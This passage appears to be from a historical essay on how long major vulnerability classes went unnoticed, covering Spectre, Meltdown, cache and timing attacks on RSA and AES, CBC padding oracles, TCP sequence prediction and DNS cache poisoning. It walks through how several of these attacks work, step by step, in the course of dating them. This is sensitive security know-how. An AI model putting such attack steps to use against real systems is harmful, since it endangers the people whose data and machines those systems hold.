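2. The attacker pushes the table and the length of the list out of the cache, for example by reading a lot of other data.
3. The attacker sends an x that is far too large, chosen so that "entry x" is a secret byte elsewhere in the program's memory.
4. While the processor waits for the length of the list, it predicts that the check will pass. It reads the secret byte, say 9, and then reads place 9 in the table, which brings that line into the cache.
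5. The length arrives and the check fails. The processor discards the work, but the line stays in the cache.
6. The attacker times a read from each of the 256 places. Only place 9 is quick, so the secret byte is 9.

The attacker can repeat this to read the program's memory byte by byte. An unoptimised version of the attack read about 10 kilobytes per second on a tablet. The program under attack has no bug in the usual sense, since its check correctly rejects the bad request.

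Kocher and colleagues also attacked branches that can lead to any address, such as a jump whose target address is stored in memory. The attacker trains the processor to predict a jump to a useful fragment of code already in the victim's memory. In their demonstration on Windows, the fragment came from a standard system library.

They also wrote a script that read the memory of the Chrome browser process it was running in. Chrome's developers had made its clock less precise to discourage timing attacks, so the researchers made their own clock from a second thread that only counted. Spectre worked on processors from Intel and AMD, and on the ARM-based chips in several popular phones.

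### How Meltdown uses a forbidden value

In Meltdown, the attacker's own program reads the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. In 2017 the major operating systems still placed the kernel's memory in every program's address space, because this made switching between the program and the kernel faster. The processor was supposed to keep ordinary programs out by checking a permission bit on each page of memory. The kernel's part of the address space usually included most or all of the computer's physical memory, so anyone who could read it could also read other programs' data.

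*Meltdown* (Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues, 2018) showed that Intel processors enforced this bit slightly too late. When a program reads a forbidden address, the processor raises a fault only when the instruction retires. Until then, out-of-order execution can let the next instructions use the forbidden value. The attacker makes one of them use the value to select which page of a 256-page array to read. The processor then raises the fault and discards the results. The fault would normally end the program too, but the attacker can catch it, or let one process crash while another does the timing. The attacker recovers the value by timing a read from each page, because the page already read is faster to read again.

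Lipp and colleagues used Meltdown to read kernel memory at up to 503 kilobytes per second, with about 0.02% of the bytes wrong, and recovered passwords saved in the Firefox browser. They could not make the attack work on AMD or ARM processors, although those chips also ran instructions past a forbidden read. A Linux patch called KAISER stops Meltdown by removing almost all kernel memory from programs' address spaces. Its designers had built it to prevent a lesser leak that reveals where the kernel sits in memory. KAISER does not stop Spectre, because the victim of a Spectre attack reads only memory it has permission to read.

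For dating purposes, Spectre and Meltdown share one description. An attacker gets a processor to run instructions that use secret data and that the processor later discards, then recovers the data from the traces those instructions leave.

### From the IBM 360/91 to the Pentium Pro

Out-of-order execution dates from the 1960s. In 1967 Robert Tomasulo of IBM published the method used for floating-point arithmetic in the company's 360/91 computer. Randal (2023), in *This is How You Lose the Transient Execution War*, explains that this machine had no separate retirement step. It committed each result as soon as it was ready, so faults could reach the operating system in a confusing order. Later designers solved that problem by adding retirement in program order. This also allowed a processor to run well ahead and then cleanly discard its work, an ability that Spectre and Meltdown exploit.

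In the early 1970s, researchers studying how many instructions a processor could run at once identified branches and memory reads as the main obstacles. Within about a decade, Randal writes, researchers were treating both as solvable, largely through prediction. By the mid-1980s, there were published surveys of branch prediction research.

Intel brought these techniques to the mass market with the Pentium Pro in November 1995. It combined caches, out-of-order execution and speculation, and people used it in servers and workstations whose operating systems were supposed to keep programs separate. Other manufacturers were selling similar processors around then, so the true start date could be a year or so earlier.

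### Testing the early warnings

After the disclosure, people searched for earlier texts that had predicted the attacks. Under the coding rule, a text counts as a first hint only if it states what the outsider controls and how the operation mishandles it.

In May 1995, Sibert, Porras and Lindell argued in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* that hardware protection received too little scrutiny compared with software, and that this imbalance was getting harder to justify as hardware became more complex. A passage quoted on Stack Exchange (2018) warns that caches could serve as covert timing channels, because a program can detect hits and misses by timing its instructions. The person who posted it thought this sounded "pretty close" to Spectre and Meltdown.

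As the reply on Stack Exchange pointed out, the passage identifies the channel through which an attacker reads the result, but not the flaw that might lead a processor to access secret data by mistake. A reader who followed its advice to manage the caches carefully might have weakened the later attacks without knowing about them. The paper came out six months before the Pentium Pro, so it could not have been a warning about that chip's behaviour in use.

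Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown attackers always have the advantage* (2018) cites a paper from the early 1990s that warned about fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. The article concludes that the vulnerabilities are old and took twenty years to exploit because exploiting them was hard. Such a warning is closer to Meltdown than one about timing alone, but to count as a hint it would also have to explain how an outsider could learn the data.

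Randal proposes a later candidate, Percival's *Cache Missing for Fun and Profit*, from 2005. Percival showed that when two threads share a processor's cache, one can spy on the other. Randal credits Percival with exploring the risks of combining speculation with shared caches and other features, and so with identifying the "essential constituents" of the 2018 attacks. But a reader who knew those constituents would still have had the hard part left, which was to realise that discarded instructions leave usable traces.

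*Covert and Side Channels Due to Processor Architecture*, a 2006 paper by Zhenghong Wang and Ruby Lee of Princeton University, came closest to anticipating Spectre and Meltdown. It described a "speculation-based covert channel" on Intel's Itanium processor, which lets two cooperating programs communicate when the system is supposed to keep them apart. On Itanium, a program can explicitly request that a value be loaded early. If the early load would cause a fault, the processor can postpone the fault and mark the register instead, and the program can check for the mark. One program can signal to another by influencing when these marks appear.

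Wang and Lee's attack leaks data through speculation, but it differs from Spectre in who sends the secret and what the speculation does. Their sender is a malicious program that already has the secret and uses speculation on Itanium to pass it on. In Spectre, the program that leaks is not malicious. The attacker tricks the processor into speculatively running the wrong part of it, which reads the secret, and the cache carries the secret out. A careful reader in 2006 would have learned that a spy program could smuggle data out, but not that a correct program could be made to give up its data. I would therefore reject the paper as a first hint, though it is a closer call than the others.

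The first text that clearly passes is a blog post of 28 July 2017 by Anders Fogh, a researcher at the German security company G DATA. Fogh suspected that an ordinary program could read kernel memory by abusing speculative execution, tried it, and published the attempt as a negative result. The post names both the forbidden read and the mechanism. Working attacks became public five months later, whereas buffer overflow and format string attacks took a decade or more to follow the first hints. Another researcher had already reported both Spectre and Meltdown privately to Intel in June, so Fogh's post did not lead to the first working attacks.

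### Why nobody looked

Processor designers wanted to make programs run faster and judged their ideas by speed. Randal finds that researchers paid little or no attention to security in the early papers on speculation and in much of the work over the following decades. The early designers deserve only mild criticism for this, since they finished the basic work long before anyone had considered attacks through caches.

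Testing against the specification would not have helped either. Kocher, Horn and colleagues (2019), in a talk also titled *Spectre Attacks*, pointed out that every part of the processor does what it should. The predictor follows past behaviour, the processor restores its registers correctly, and caches are allowed to keep data. *When Performance Is Pursued Above All* (Communications of the ACM, 2018) reported that Intel first responded to the disclosure by saying its chips were "operating as designed". In SQL injection, too, every component worked as specified.

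Researchers knew that caches leak, but they treated this mainly as a problem for people who write encryption software. Lipp and colleagues say that industry and academics had accepted such leaks as a "necessary evil" of efficient computing. If an encryption program leaked its key through the cache, people regarded that as a bug in the program, so processor designers had little reason to ask what else the cache might reveal.

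Some of the people best placed to find Meltdown considered the possibility and dismissed it. On 3 August 2016, Fogh and Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology discussed whether something like Meltdown might exist. They were at the Black Hat security conference in Las Vegas to present another attack on the boundary between programs and the kernel. According to Gruss's chronology in *Transient Execution Attacks* (2018), they concluded "that a bug of that dimension would have been found long ago". This is one participant's summary from two years later, but Fogh similarly wrote in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018) that he thought most people in the field did not believe such a bug existed.

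The argument has some force, because most enormous flaws that people imagine in widely used products turn out not to exist, but its strength depends on how hard others had looked. The Pentium Pro was almost 21 years old at the time. If such a flaw had a 20% chance of being found each year, the probability of its staying hidden that long would be less than 1%. If the chance was only 3% a year, the probability would be a little over half, and the lack of a discovery would be weak evidence of safety. Fogh and Gruss were in effect assuming a thorough search that had not taken place.

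Experts who assume that somebody else would already have found a flaw have less reason to look for it, and if enough of them assume this, the flaw can stay hidden. When Fogh tried to interest the Graz researchers in the idea in the spring of 2017, all of them, Fogh included, were "super skeptical". The Graz group was busy and decided to finish its other projects first, while Fogh kept working on the idea in the evenings.

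### Whether the attack mattered before the cloud

One objection to counting from 1995 is that the attack would have been of little use then. Kocher and colleagues say the main danger arises when an attacker can run code on the same processor as the victim. In the 1990s most personal computers had one user, who could read their own files without an attack. Cloud companies changed this by renting space on the same machine to customers who did not know each other.

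But people were sharing computers long before that. Butler Lampson wrote about preventing leaks between programs on one machine in 1973. *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, a paper from 1992, advises builders of systems for classified data not to process different levels of secrecy on the same processor. It deals with malicious programs that send data out on purpose, but it shows that some users had secrets to protect from others on the same machine. Universities and companies also ran servers with many accounts, and expected the operating system to keep one user out of another's data.

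Browsers are weaker evidence for an early date. They have run strangers' scripts since the mid-1990s, but the script Kocher and colleagues wrote depended on a modern browser to compile it into fast machine code and let it build a precise clock.

The start-date rule depends on whether the attack would have defeated a protection that people relied on, and on shared servers in 1995 it would have. Low value cannot explain the whole lag, because Amazon opened its cloud computing service in August 2006 and the attacks stayed hidden for another eleven years.

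### The lags

| Start date | Lag to Wang and Lee (2006), if accepted as a hint | Lag to Fogh's post (July 2017) | Lag to the first public working attack (January 2018) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasulo's method published, 1967 | about 39 years | about 50 years | about 50 years 6 months |
| Pentium Pro, November 1995 | about 11 years | 21 years 9 months | 22 years 2 months |
| Amazon's cloud service, August 2006 | less than a year | 10 years 11 months | 11 years 4 months |
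| Oldest Intel designs in the Meltdown tests, 2010 | none | about 7 years | about 7 years 6 months |

General recognition came within days of publication, so it has no column of its own. By 9 January 2018 Microsoft was offering patches for 41 of the 45 versions of Windows it supported, according to Communications of the ACM. Manufacturers could act this quickly because they had known privately since June 2017. That month Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero, one of several researchers who found the attacks that year, reported Spectre to Intel. Measuring the lag to that report instead of to publication would shorten it by seven months. An intelligence agency may have known even earlier. The security expert Bruce Schneier told the magazine that "we have no idea" whether one had used the flaw.

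The 1967 date is too early because the finished attack would not have worked on the 360/91. Dating Rowhammer from the first memory chip has the same problem. The 2010 date shows only how far back the researchers tested. They found no older hardware that resisted the attack, whereas the Rowhammer study did.

That leaves 22 years as the best figure, though it is more certain for Spectre than for Meltdown. Spectre needs a processor that predicts branches, runs ahead on its predictions, and doesn't undo the resulting cache changes when a prediction is wrong. The Pentium Pro does all three. Meltdown also needs the processor to use the forbidden value before the fault arrives. Lipp and colleagues suggest that a processor that runs less far ahead might not do so in time, so settling Meltdown's start date would take a test on a working Pentium Pro.

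## Timelines from cryptography: timing attacks and padding oracles

A cipher is a mathematical procedure that uses a key to scramble a message, and cryptographers may spend years trying to break a new one before they trust it. Kelsey, Schneier and colleagues pointed out in *Side Channel Cryptanalysis of Product Ciphers* (1998) that this work had traditionally examined only the mathematics. But the time a computer takes to run the cipher, and the error messages it sends, can also depend on secret data.

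A small leak can be enough because most ciphers repeat a simple step, called a round, many times. A single round is weak, and anyone who knew much about its input could quickly work out the part of the key it uses. The whole cipher is strong because outsiders see only its input and final output. A side channel reveals something about the values in between.

The designers of the cipher IDEA built it to resist every form of cryptanalysis publicly known at the time. IDEA's multiplication rule treats zero as a special case, and some programs skipped the multiplication when an input was zero. Kelsey and colleagues confirmed that the encryption program PGP 2.3 ran measurably faster when this happened, and described how to recover the key from the timings.

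### How running time reveals an RSA key

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented RSA in 1977. It gives each user a public key for encrypting and a private key for decrypting. To decrypt a message y, the computer raises y to a secret power x and keeps the remainder after dividing by a public number. Because x is very large, a simple program works through the binary digits of x one at a time. It squares the running result at every digit, and also multiplies by y if the digit is 1.

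A key with more ones therefore takes longer, but that reveals only roughly how many ones there are. Paul Kocher, who later helped to discover Spectre, found a way to get the digits themselves. On 10 December 1995 Kocher (1995), in *Announce*, told the Cypherpunks mailing list that the time a computer takes to process messages can reveal its secret keys. The full method appeared in 1996, when Kocher, in *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems*, explained that the time for a multiplication varies slightly with the numbers involved. Suppose an attacker has timed the target on many known messages and already has the first ten digits of x. The attacker then does the following:

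1. For each message, run the first ten steps on another computer, which gives the number the target had reached.
2. Work out how long it would take to multiply that number by y.
3. Compare these times with the target's total times. If messages with a slow multiplication also tend to have long totals, the target did the multiplication and the eleventh digit is 1. If there is no connection, the digit is 0.
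4. Use the same measurements to find the twelfth digit, and so on.

Kocher tested this on the same kind of computation in RSAREF, a cryptography library, running on a 120 MHz Pentium. A multiplication took 1,168 microseconds on average, with a standard deviation of 12. The standard deviation of the whole computation was 235, so each digit contributed little of the variation. With 250 timings, Kocher could still tell a right guess about the next two digits from a wrong one 88.5% of the time. After a wrong guess, later predictions stop matching the measurements, so the attacker can notice the mistake and go back.

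Adding random delays is a weak defence, because an attacker can average them out with more measurements. Kocher recommended blinding, in which the computer multiplies each message by a secret random number before the computation and removes that number's effect afterwards. Because the attacker doesn't know which numbers the computer is multiplying, they can't predict how long the multiplications will take.

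Kocher's announcement came about 18 years after the invention of RSA in 1977, but the start date requires a system in ordinary use. Lotus Notes, an office program released in December 1989, used RSA to identify users across a network. Counting from that release gives a lag of six years, though an earlier product could lengthen it. The end date is also slightly early, because Kocher reported a success rate for guesses, not a complete key, and described the attack on a faster way of computing RSA as still theoretical. David Brumley and Dan Boneh provided conclusive evidence in 2003 by recovering a private key from a web server over a local network.

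### The table lookups that reviewers judged safe

In 1997 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began choosing a new encryption standard. Its reviewers rated the operations in each finalist for resistance to timing attacks and worried most about multiplications and variable shifts. *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2000) described table lookup as "not vulnerable to timing attacks". The winning cipher became AES in 2001, and fast AES software relied heavily on table lookups.

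The reviewers' rating was wrong because table entries don't all take the same time to read. The cache makes recently used entries quicker to read. Bernstein wrote in *AES timing variability at a glance* that the claim that AES lookups could easily run in constant time "was, and is, incorrect".

In the first round of AES, the position of a table lookup reveals the key. The program combines each byte of the message with a byte of the key by XOR, which compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 wherever they differ, and uses the result as a position in a table of 256 entries. A typical cache line holds 16 of these entries, so an attacker who learns which line the program read knows the first four bits of the position.

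Suppose the message byte is 0110 1100 and the key byte is 1010 0011. Their XOR is 1100 1111, so the program reads the cache line that holds the table positions beginning with 1100. The attacker knows the message, computes 0110 XOR 1100, and gets 1010, the first half of the key byte. Lookups in the next round reveal the other half.

In November 2004, Bernstein reported in *Cache-timing attacks on AES* (2004) that a simple cache-timing attack revealed some key bits, and by April 2005 Bernstein had recovered a complete key from a test server. In *AES cache timing attack* (2005), Gutmann objected that Bernstein had written the server specially to answer the attacker's requests, whereas a real one would close the connection after the first bad message. Gutmann advised against writing servers that behave like Bernstein's.

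Osvik, Shamir and Tromer answered this objection with an attack on a real system, first published in short form in 2006. The full version, *Efficient Cache Attacks on AES, and Countermeasures* (Tromer, Osvik and Shamir, 2009), describes how they attacked the disk encryption built into Linux. Their program needed only permission to write to a file on the disk. It filled the cache with its own data, made the system encrypt something, and timed how long its data took to read again. Slow reads showed where the encryption had pushed that data out. They recovered the whole key after 800 writes, 65 milliseconds of measurements and three seconds of analysis. Gutmann was right to doubt Bernstein's attack, which had found nothing on the same system in ten hours, but he was wrong to dismiss the whole class of attacks.

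Percival used the cache to attack RSA. In the OpenSSL library, squaring and multiplying used different areas of memory, so a spy program on the same processor could tell them apart. The order of the operations revealed about 200 of the 512 bits in each of two secret exponents. Traces of which stored number OpenSSL used in each multiplication revealed about 110 more, enough to break the key. Blinding the message would not have prevented this, because the order of the operations depends only on the exponent.

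Warnings about cache timing were in print before NIST chose AES. Kocher wrote in 1996 that cache hits could affect the timing of DES, Blowfish and other ciphers that use tables. Two years later, Kelsey and colleagues said they believed such attacks were possible. Bernstein's critics and supporters argued over why the selection process had missed the problem. In a second post under the same title, Gutmann suggested that the process had used a simplified picture of hardware that was good enough for most purposes, as Newtonian physics is. That fits NIST's report, which rates each operation without regard to what the processor did before it.

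AES is also too recent to serve as the start date for this class of attack. According to Tromer and colleagues, Tsunoo and others had been devising timing attacks on the tables of MISTY1 and DES since 2002. Table-based ciphers and caches were both common by 1993, when Intel's Pentium gave ordinary programs a processor-cycle counter they could use as a precise clock. Counting from 1993, the lag to Tsunoo's first attack is about nine years.

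### One byte of a padding oracle

Block ciphers encrypt a fixed number of bytes at a time, 16 for AES. If a program encrypted each block separately, identical message blocks would look identical to an eavesdropper. Cipher block chaining (CBC), which IBM engineers devised in 1976, prevents this by XORing each message block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it. The receiver decrypts each block and then XORs the result with the previous ciphertext block.

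Messages rarely fill the last block exactly, so the sender adds padding. In a common scheme, each padding byte holds the number of bytes added, so one byte of padding is 1, two bytes are 2, 2, and so on. The receiver checks the padding before removing it. If an outsider can tell from the receiver's reaction whether the padding was valid, the outsider has a padding oracle.

*CBC Padding* (Vaudenay, 2001) showed that this yes-or-no answer is enough to decrypt messages without the key. Suppose an intercepted block encrypts text ending in the letter K, which computers store as 75, and the ciphertext block before it ends in the byte 200. When the receiver decrypts the intercepted block, the last byte first comes out as 131, which the receiver then XORs with 200 to get 75. The attacker can see the 200 but doesn't know the 131 or the 75.

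1. The attacker sends the receiver a made-up block followed by the intercepted one.
2. The receiver decrypts the intercepted block, gets 131 at the end, and XORs it with the last byte of the made-up block. For most values the result is not valid padding, and the receiver reports an error.
3. The attacker tries 0, 1, 2 and so on as the last byte of the made-up block. At 130 the padding error disappears, because 131 XOR 130 is 1.
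4. The attacker computes 130 XOR 1, which is 131, and then 131 XOR 200, which is 75, the letter K.

A byte has 256 possible values, so finding the last byte takes at most 256 guesses and about 128 on average. Occasionally the padding is valid because the block happens to end in 2, 2, which the attacker can detect by changing the second-last byte and trying again. To find the second-last byte, the attacker sets the last byte so that it decrypts to 2, then searches for a value that makes the second-last byte 2 as well. A 16-byte block takes about 2,048 guesses on average, however long the key is.

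Some protocols were more exposed than others. SSL and its successor TLS, which protect web traffic, end the session after a padding error, so the attacker cannot keep guessing under the same key. In *Security Flaws Induced by CBC Padding*, Vaudenay therefore considered the attack less practical against TLS than against WTLS, a version for mobile phones. WTLS sent its padding warnings unencrypted and seldom ended a session because of them.

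### Repairs that closed one route at a time

Cryptographers already knew of a similar attack on RSA. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to exploit servers that revealed whether a decrypted RSA message began with the right padding bytes. RSA lets an attacker multiply the hidden message by a chosen number without knowing the message. Each time the server accepts the product, the attacker learns that the product lies within a certain range, and after about a million attempts only one possible message remains.

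The designers of TLS 1.0 responded in 1999 by telling servers to treat badly padded RSA messages just like good ones. But in the same standard they increased the danger for CBC by giving its padding mistakes their own error code, which SSL 3.0 had not had.

Even after the RSA repair, Hanno Böck, Juraj Somorovsky and Craig Young found in their 2017 ROBOT study that servers belonging to Facebook, PayPal and others were still vulnerable to Bleichenbacher's attack or slight variations of it. The standard's instruction was clear, but every developer had to implement it without leaving any visible difference between the server's responses to valid and invalid padding.

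CBC padding went through a longer series of repairs. *Security of CBC Ciphersuites in SSL/TLS* (2004), a collection of messages by OpenSSL developer Bodo Möller, records the early ones. In December 2001 OpenSSL's developers began returning the same error for bad padding as for a failed authentication check. Brice Canvel showed in February 2003 that the two cases still took different amounts of time, because the server skipped the authentication check when the padding was bad. Canvel used this timing difference to intercept passwords. An email program that logs in every few minutes sends the same password in each new session, so an attacker can spread the guesses over many sessions.

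OpenSSL's developers then made the server do the integrity check even when the padding was wrong, which made the timing "(nearly) uniform". The TLS 1.2 standard of 2008 recommended the same fix and said the remaining timing difference was believed to be too small to exploit. In 2013 Nadhem AlFardan and Kenneth Paterson exploited it in an attack called Lucky Thirteen.

SSL 3.0 ignored the value of every padding byte except the last, and its authentication check did not cover the padding. No update to a server could fix this. Möller explained in a November 2003 message that an attacker could replace a final block full of padding with a secret block from earlier in the session. The receiver would accept it about once in 256 times, and each acceptance would reveal a byte. Many browsers retried with an older version when a connection failed, so an attacker could force two modern programs back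 to SSL 3.0 by disrupting the connection, although OpenSSL had said that this would not be easy. Möller, Thai Duong and Krzysztof Kotowicz published the attack as POODLE in October 2014, almost eleven years after Möller's message.

New vulnerabilities to Kocher's timing attacks still appear too. In September 2025 OpenSSL's developers fixed a timing leak that could have revealed private keys on some ARM processors. The leak was in their code for SM2, a Chinese signature standard.

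### What the proofs left out

Vaudenay first presented the padding attack at the CRYPTO conference in August 2001. The next day, at the same conference, Hugo Krawczyk presented a proof that SSL's way of combining authentication with CBC encryption was secure. A month later, Möller told the TLS working group that this conclusion fails if an attacker can tell a padding error from an authentication error. Krawczyk's proof was mathematically correct, but it assumed an attacker who cannot see how the receiver reacts to bad padding.

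Vaudenay found the same gap in HCBC, a modified form of chaining that also had a security proof. Padding errors in HCBC exposed part of the secret key itself.

Every such proof depends on a definition of security, which states what the attacker can do and must not learn. A basic definition lets the attacker choose messages and see them encrypted. Chosen-ciphertext security also lets the attacker submit altered ciphertexts and see how they decrypt. Theorists had defined this by the early 1990s, and the padding attacks later made it a practical requirement. Protocol designers moved to authenticated encryption, in which the receiver rejects an altered message before processing its contents. TLS 1.3, published in 2018, allows only authenticated encryption and drops the use of RSA that Bleichenbacher attacked. Newer definitions let the attacker distinguish between kinds of decryption error.

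To defend against timing attacks, cryptographers adopted the rule that secret data must not influence which instructions a program runs or which memory addresses it reads. Percival recommended this in 2005 and warned that it would be a dramatic change, since OpenSSL's code for large numbers alone contained more than a thousand "if" statements. The rule depends on assumptions about the processor, and Spectre later violated one by making processors run instructions the program would have skipped.

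### The lags

| Attack class and start date | First hint | First working attack | General recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing attacks on RSA, from its invention in 1977 | December 1995: about 18 years | 1996: about 19 years | October 2000 at the latest: about 23 years |
| Timing attacks on RSA, from Lotus Notes in December 1989 | December 1995: 6 years | 1996: about 7 years | October 2000 at the latest: about 11 years |
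| Cache attacks on cipher tables, 1993 | 1996: about 3 years | 2002: about 9 years | 2008 at the latest: about 15 years |
| Cache attacks on AES alone, 2001 | 1996: before the start date | November 2004: about 3 years | 2008 at the latest: about 7 years |
| Attacks on RSA padding, from the first SSL servers in 1995 | 1998: about 3 years | 1998: about 3 years | 1999: about 4 years |
| Attacks on CBC padding, from the invention of chaining in 1976 | August 2001: about 25 years | February 2003: about 27 years | December 2001: about 25 years |
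| Attacks on CBC padding, from SSL 3.0 in 1996 | August 2001: about 5 years | February 2003: about 7 years | December 2001: about 5 years |

NIST's report gives the latest date by which timing attacks were generally recognized, because its reviewers were checking ciphers for weaknesses nobody had yet reported. For cache attacks, that date is 2008, when Intel announced processor instructions that perform AES without tables.

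The start dates of 1976 and 1977 are too early. Chaining is harmless until a receiver checks the padding on messages from strangers and reacts visibly, a practice that SSL 3.0 brought into wide use. With the later start dates, a working attack in each of these classes appeared within about nine years, far less than the 22 years for Spectre.

OpenSSL's developers changed their code fourteen months before Canvel intercepted a password, so the CBC padding weakness was generally recognized before the first working attack, rather than afterwards as with buffer overflows and format strings. It probably helped that cryptographers are used to acting on theoretical weaknesses.

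The two padding attacks may belong to one class. Vaudenay acknowledged Bleichenbacher's work as a similar attack and cited a 1996 paper in which Steven Bellovin used a receiver's reaction to a bad checksum against IPsec, a protocol for encrypting network traffic. If the coding sentence covers any visible reaction to a badly formed message, Bellovin's paper is the first hint of the class, Bleichenbacher's is the first working attack, and Vaudenay's is a variant. Counting RSA padding and CBC padding as independent classes would then add two short lags to the sample for a single mechanism.

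## Timelines from internet protocols: TCP sequence numbers and DNS cache poisoning

OpenSSL's developers began repairing the CBC padding weakness before there was a working attack, but suppliers of TCP and DNS software were much slower. Researchers described attacks on both protocols within a few years of the start date, but most suppliers took more than a decade to respond effectively.

TCP (Transmission Control Protocol) carries email, most web pages and much other internet traffic. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates names such as example.com into the numerical addresses that computers use. In both, a computer judges whether a message is genuine partly by checking a number in it, so an attacker who can guess the number can pose as someone else.

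### How a guessed number opens a connection

The sender of an internet packet fills in the source address, so a stranger can write in someone else's. But any reply goes to the real owner of that address. TCP opens a connection with three messages, which the standard, *Transmission Control Protocol* (1981), calls a three-way handshake:

1. The client sends the server a starting number, from which it will count the data it sends.
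2. The server acknowledges that number and sends a starting number of its own to the address the client gave.
3. The client acknowledges the server's number, and data can flow.

A client with a false address never receives the second message, so it can send the third only if it predicts the server's number. The text of the standard in Connected: An Internet Encyclopedia explains that this number came from a clock that ticked about every four microseconds, and was meant to stop stray packets from an old connection being mistaken for part of a new one. TCP's designers did not intend it as a security measure.

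The number began to matter for security in 1983, when Berkeley released 4.2BSD, a version of Unix with remote commands. Users of a trusted machine could run commands on another machine without a password, and the second machine recognised the first only by its address. Morris (1985), in *A Weakness in the 4.2BSD Unix TCP/IP Software*, explained that 4.2BSD's starting numbers were easy to predict. The system kept one counter for all connections, and added 128 to it every second and 64 after each new connection. The attack goes as follows:

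1. The attacker floods a port on the trusted machine with connection requests until its queue is full. Otherwise that machine would receive a reply it had not asked for and tell the server to drop the connection.
2. The attacker opens an ordinary connection to the server and notes its starting number, say 5,000.
3. The attacker sends the server a connection request in the trusted machine's name. The server replies to the trusted machine with the number 5,064, and the reply is lost in the full queue.
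4. The attacker acknowledges 5,064 without having seen it, then sends a command, which the server runs.

Morris wrote that the method "does in fact work fairly reliably". Bell Labs gave away its technical reports, so his report counts as public. It contains both the first hint of the attack and the first working version.

### Ten years of doubt about TCP

In the next version, 4.3BSD, the counter rose by 125,000 a second instead of 128. Steven Bellovin, also of Bell Labs, showed in April 1989 that this made no real difference. An attacker who has seen one of the server's numbers can estimate the next from the time elapsed. If the attacker measures that time to within 10 milliseconds, a counter running at the standard's full 250,000 steps a second leaves only 2,500 possible numbers. At five seconds per attempt, the attacker has a reasonable chance of success in about two hours and is almost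 certain to succeed within a day. *A Look Back at "Security Problems in the TCP/IP Protocol Suite"* reprinted Bellovin's argument with his comments in 2004.

Few people took up the warning, even after Morris became notorious for writing the worm of November 1988. Ten days after the worm's release, Dennis Ritchie, posting as dmr (1988) in *Morris Tech Report*, recommended the 1985 note to anyone interested in network security. Gwyn (1988) replied that, according to local experts, the weakness had become harder to exploit. Bellovin later heard that analysts doing classified work had examined such attacks and judged them infeasible. Kletnieks (2009), in *Dan Kaminsky*, recalled the issue as "mostly-theoretical" in those years, although Morris had reported that the attack worked.

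In December 1994 Kevin Mitnick used Morris's method to break into the computers of Tsutomu Shimomura, a security researcher. Vendors generally tried to fix the flaw after that, as Network World reported in 2001, but they did not add all the protections Bellovin had recommended. Bellovin's 1996 remedy gives each connection its own series of sequence numbers, which the server computes by applying a cryptographic function to the addresses and ports at both ends. An attacker then cannot use the numbers from their own connection to predict those of anyone else's.

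Many suppliers instead added a random amount to the counter each time, which took less computation. In 2001 Tim Newsham pointed out that the sum of many random amounts tends to fall close to its average, so an attacker has far fewer numbers to try than it seems. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's standards, issued Bellovin's method as a standards-track document in 2012. Eddy's *Transmission Control Protocol (TCP)*, the new TCP standard of 2022, incorporated that document.

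### How a resolver chooses an answer

Paul Mockapetris designed DNS in 1983. When a program needs the address for a name, it asks a resolver, a server usually run by the user's internet provider or employer. The resolver asks the nameserver responsible for that domain, then caches the answer and gives it to everyone who asks until it expires. An attacker who gets a false answer into the cache can misdirect every user who asks the resolver for that name during that time.

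According to *Measures for Making DNS More Resilient against Forged Answers* (Hubert and van Mook, 2009), the resolver accepts an answer only if it repeats the question, carries the same 16-bit identification number (ID), comes from the address the resolver asked, and arrives at the port the question was sent from. A port is a number that identifies which program on a computer should receive a packet. The resolver accepts the first answer that passes these checks and generally ignores any that come later.

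An attacker can exploit this either by running a genuine nameserver and adding false records about other domains to its answers, or by forging an answer from someone else's nameserver and getting it to the resolver before the real one. Bellovin described the second method in the 1989 paper and noted that some resolvers always started numbering their questions at zero.

### The paper that Bellovin held back

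Bellovin went further in 1990 with a paper on using DNS to break into computers, but it was not published until 1995 (Atkins and Austein, 2004, *Threat Analysis of the Domain Name System (DNS)*). In the abstract of *Using the Domain Name System for System Break-ins* (1995), Bellovin says that Mockapetris was the first to notice the vulnerability.

Berkeley's remote commands looked up the name for a caller's address and checked whether that name was on a list of trusted machines. But whoever controls a block of addresses also controls the names returned for them, so an attacker with such a block could claim to be any machine on the list. The obvious repair is to look up the claimed name as well and check that it maps to the caller's address. An attacker could defeat that check by first planting a matching false record in the resolver's cache.

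Holding back the paper did not keep the problem secret for long. Bernstein (1998), in *tcpd -DPARANOID doesn't work, and never did*, wrote that the simple form of the attack became widely known in mid-1991. Christoph Schuba, a student at Purdue University, described cache poisoning fully in a master's thesis and tested DNS break-ins on a local network. The flaw was still there in April 1997, when Spafford, who worked with Schuba, told Bugtraq that they had sent the thesis to CERT, Sun, DEC and others in 1992 and delayed publication for a year so that people could repair their code.

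Three months after Spafford's message, Eugene Kashpureff, who ran a rival to the main domain name registry, planted false records that sent the registry's visitors to his own site. Defenders now often call this form of cache poisoning the Kashpureff attack. The main defence is for a resolver to ignore any record outside the domain it queried.

### The odds of forging an answer

That defence does nothing against a forged answer that appears to come from the right nameserver. When a resolver picks its IDs at random but always uses the same port, as most did before 2008, each forged answer has a one in 65,536 chance of carrying the right ID. If the real answer takes a tenth of a second to arrive and the attacker sends 7,000 forgeries a second, 700 arrive first. That gives the attacker about a 1.1% chance of success per attempt, so an even chance of succeeding at least once takes about 65 attempts.

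The resolver seemed to allow very few races, because once it has the real answer, it does not repeat the query until that answer expires. The domain's owner sets how long that takes. At one race an hour, 65 races take almost three days, and at one a day they take more than two months.

Paul Vixie, who was responsible for BIND, the most widely used DNS software, relied on this argument for years. He knew about the problem by 1995, when he warned in a section of *DNS and BIND Security Issues* called "What We Cannot Fix" that a determined attacker could try all the numbers very quickly (quoted in Bellovin, 2008, *Kaminsky finds DNS exploit*). Around 2000 Bernstein wrote DNS software that sent each question from a random port. Vixie (2009), in *Dan Kaminsky*, recalled thinking that this was a lot of complexity "for a problem that can occur at most once per DNS TTL" (the TTL, or time to live,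 is how long an answer remains valid).

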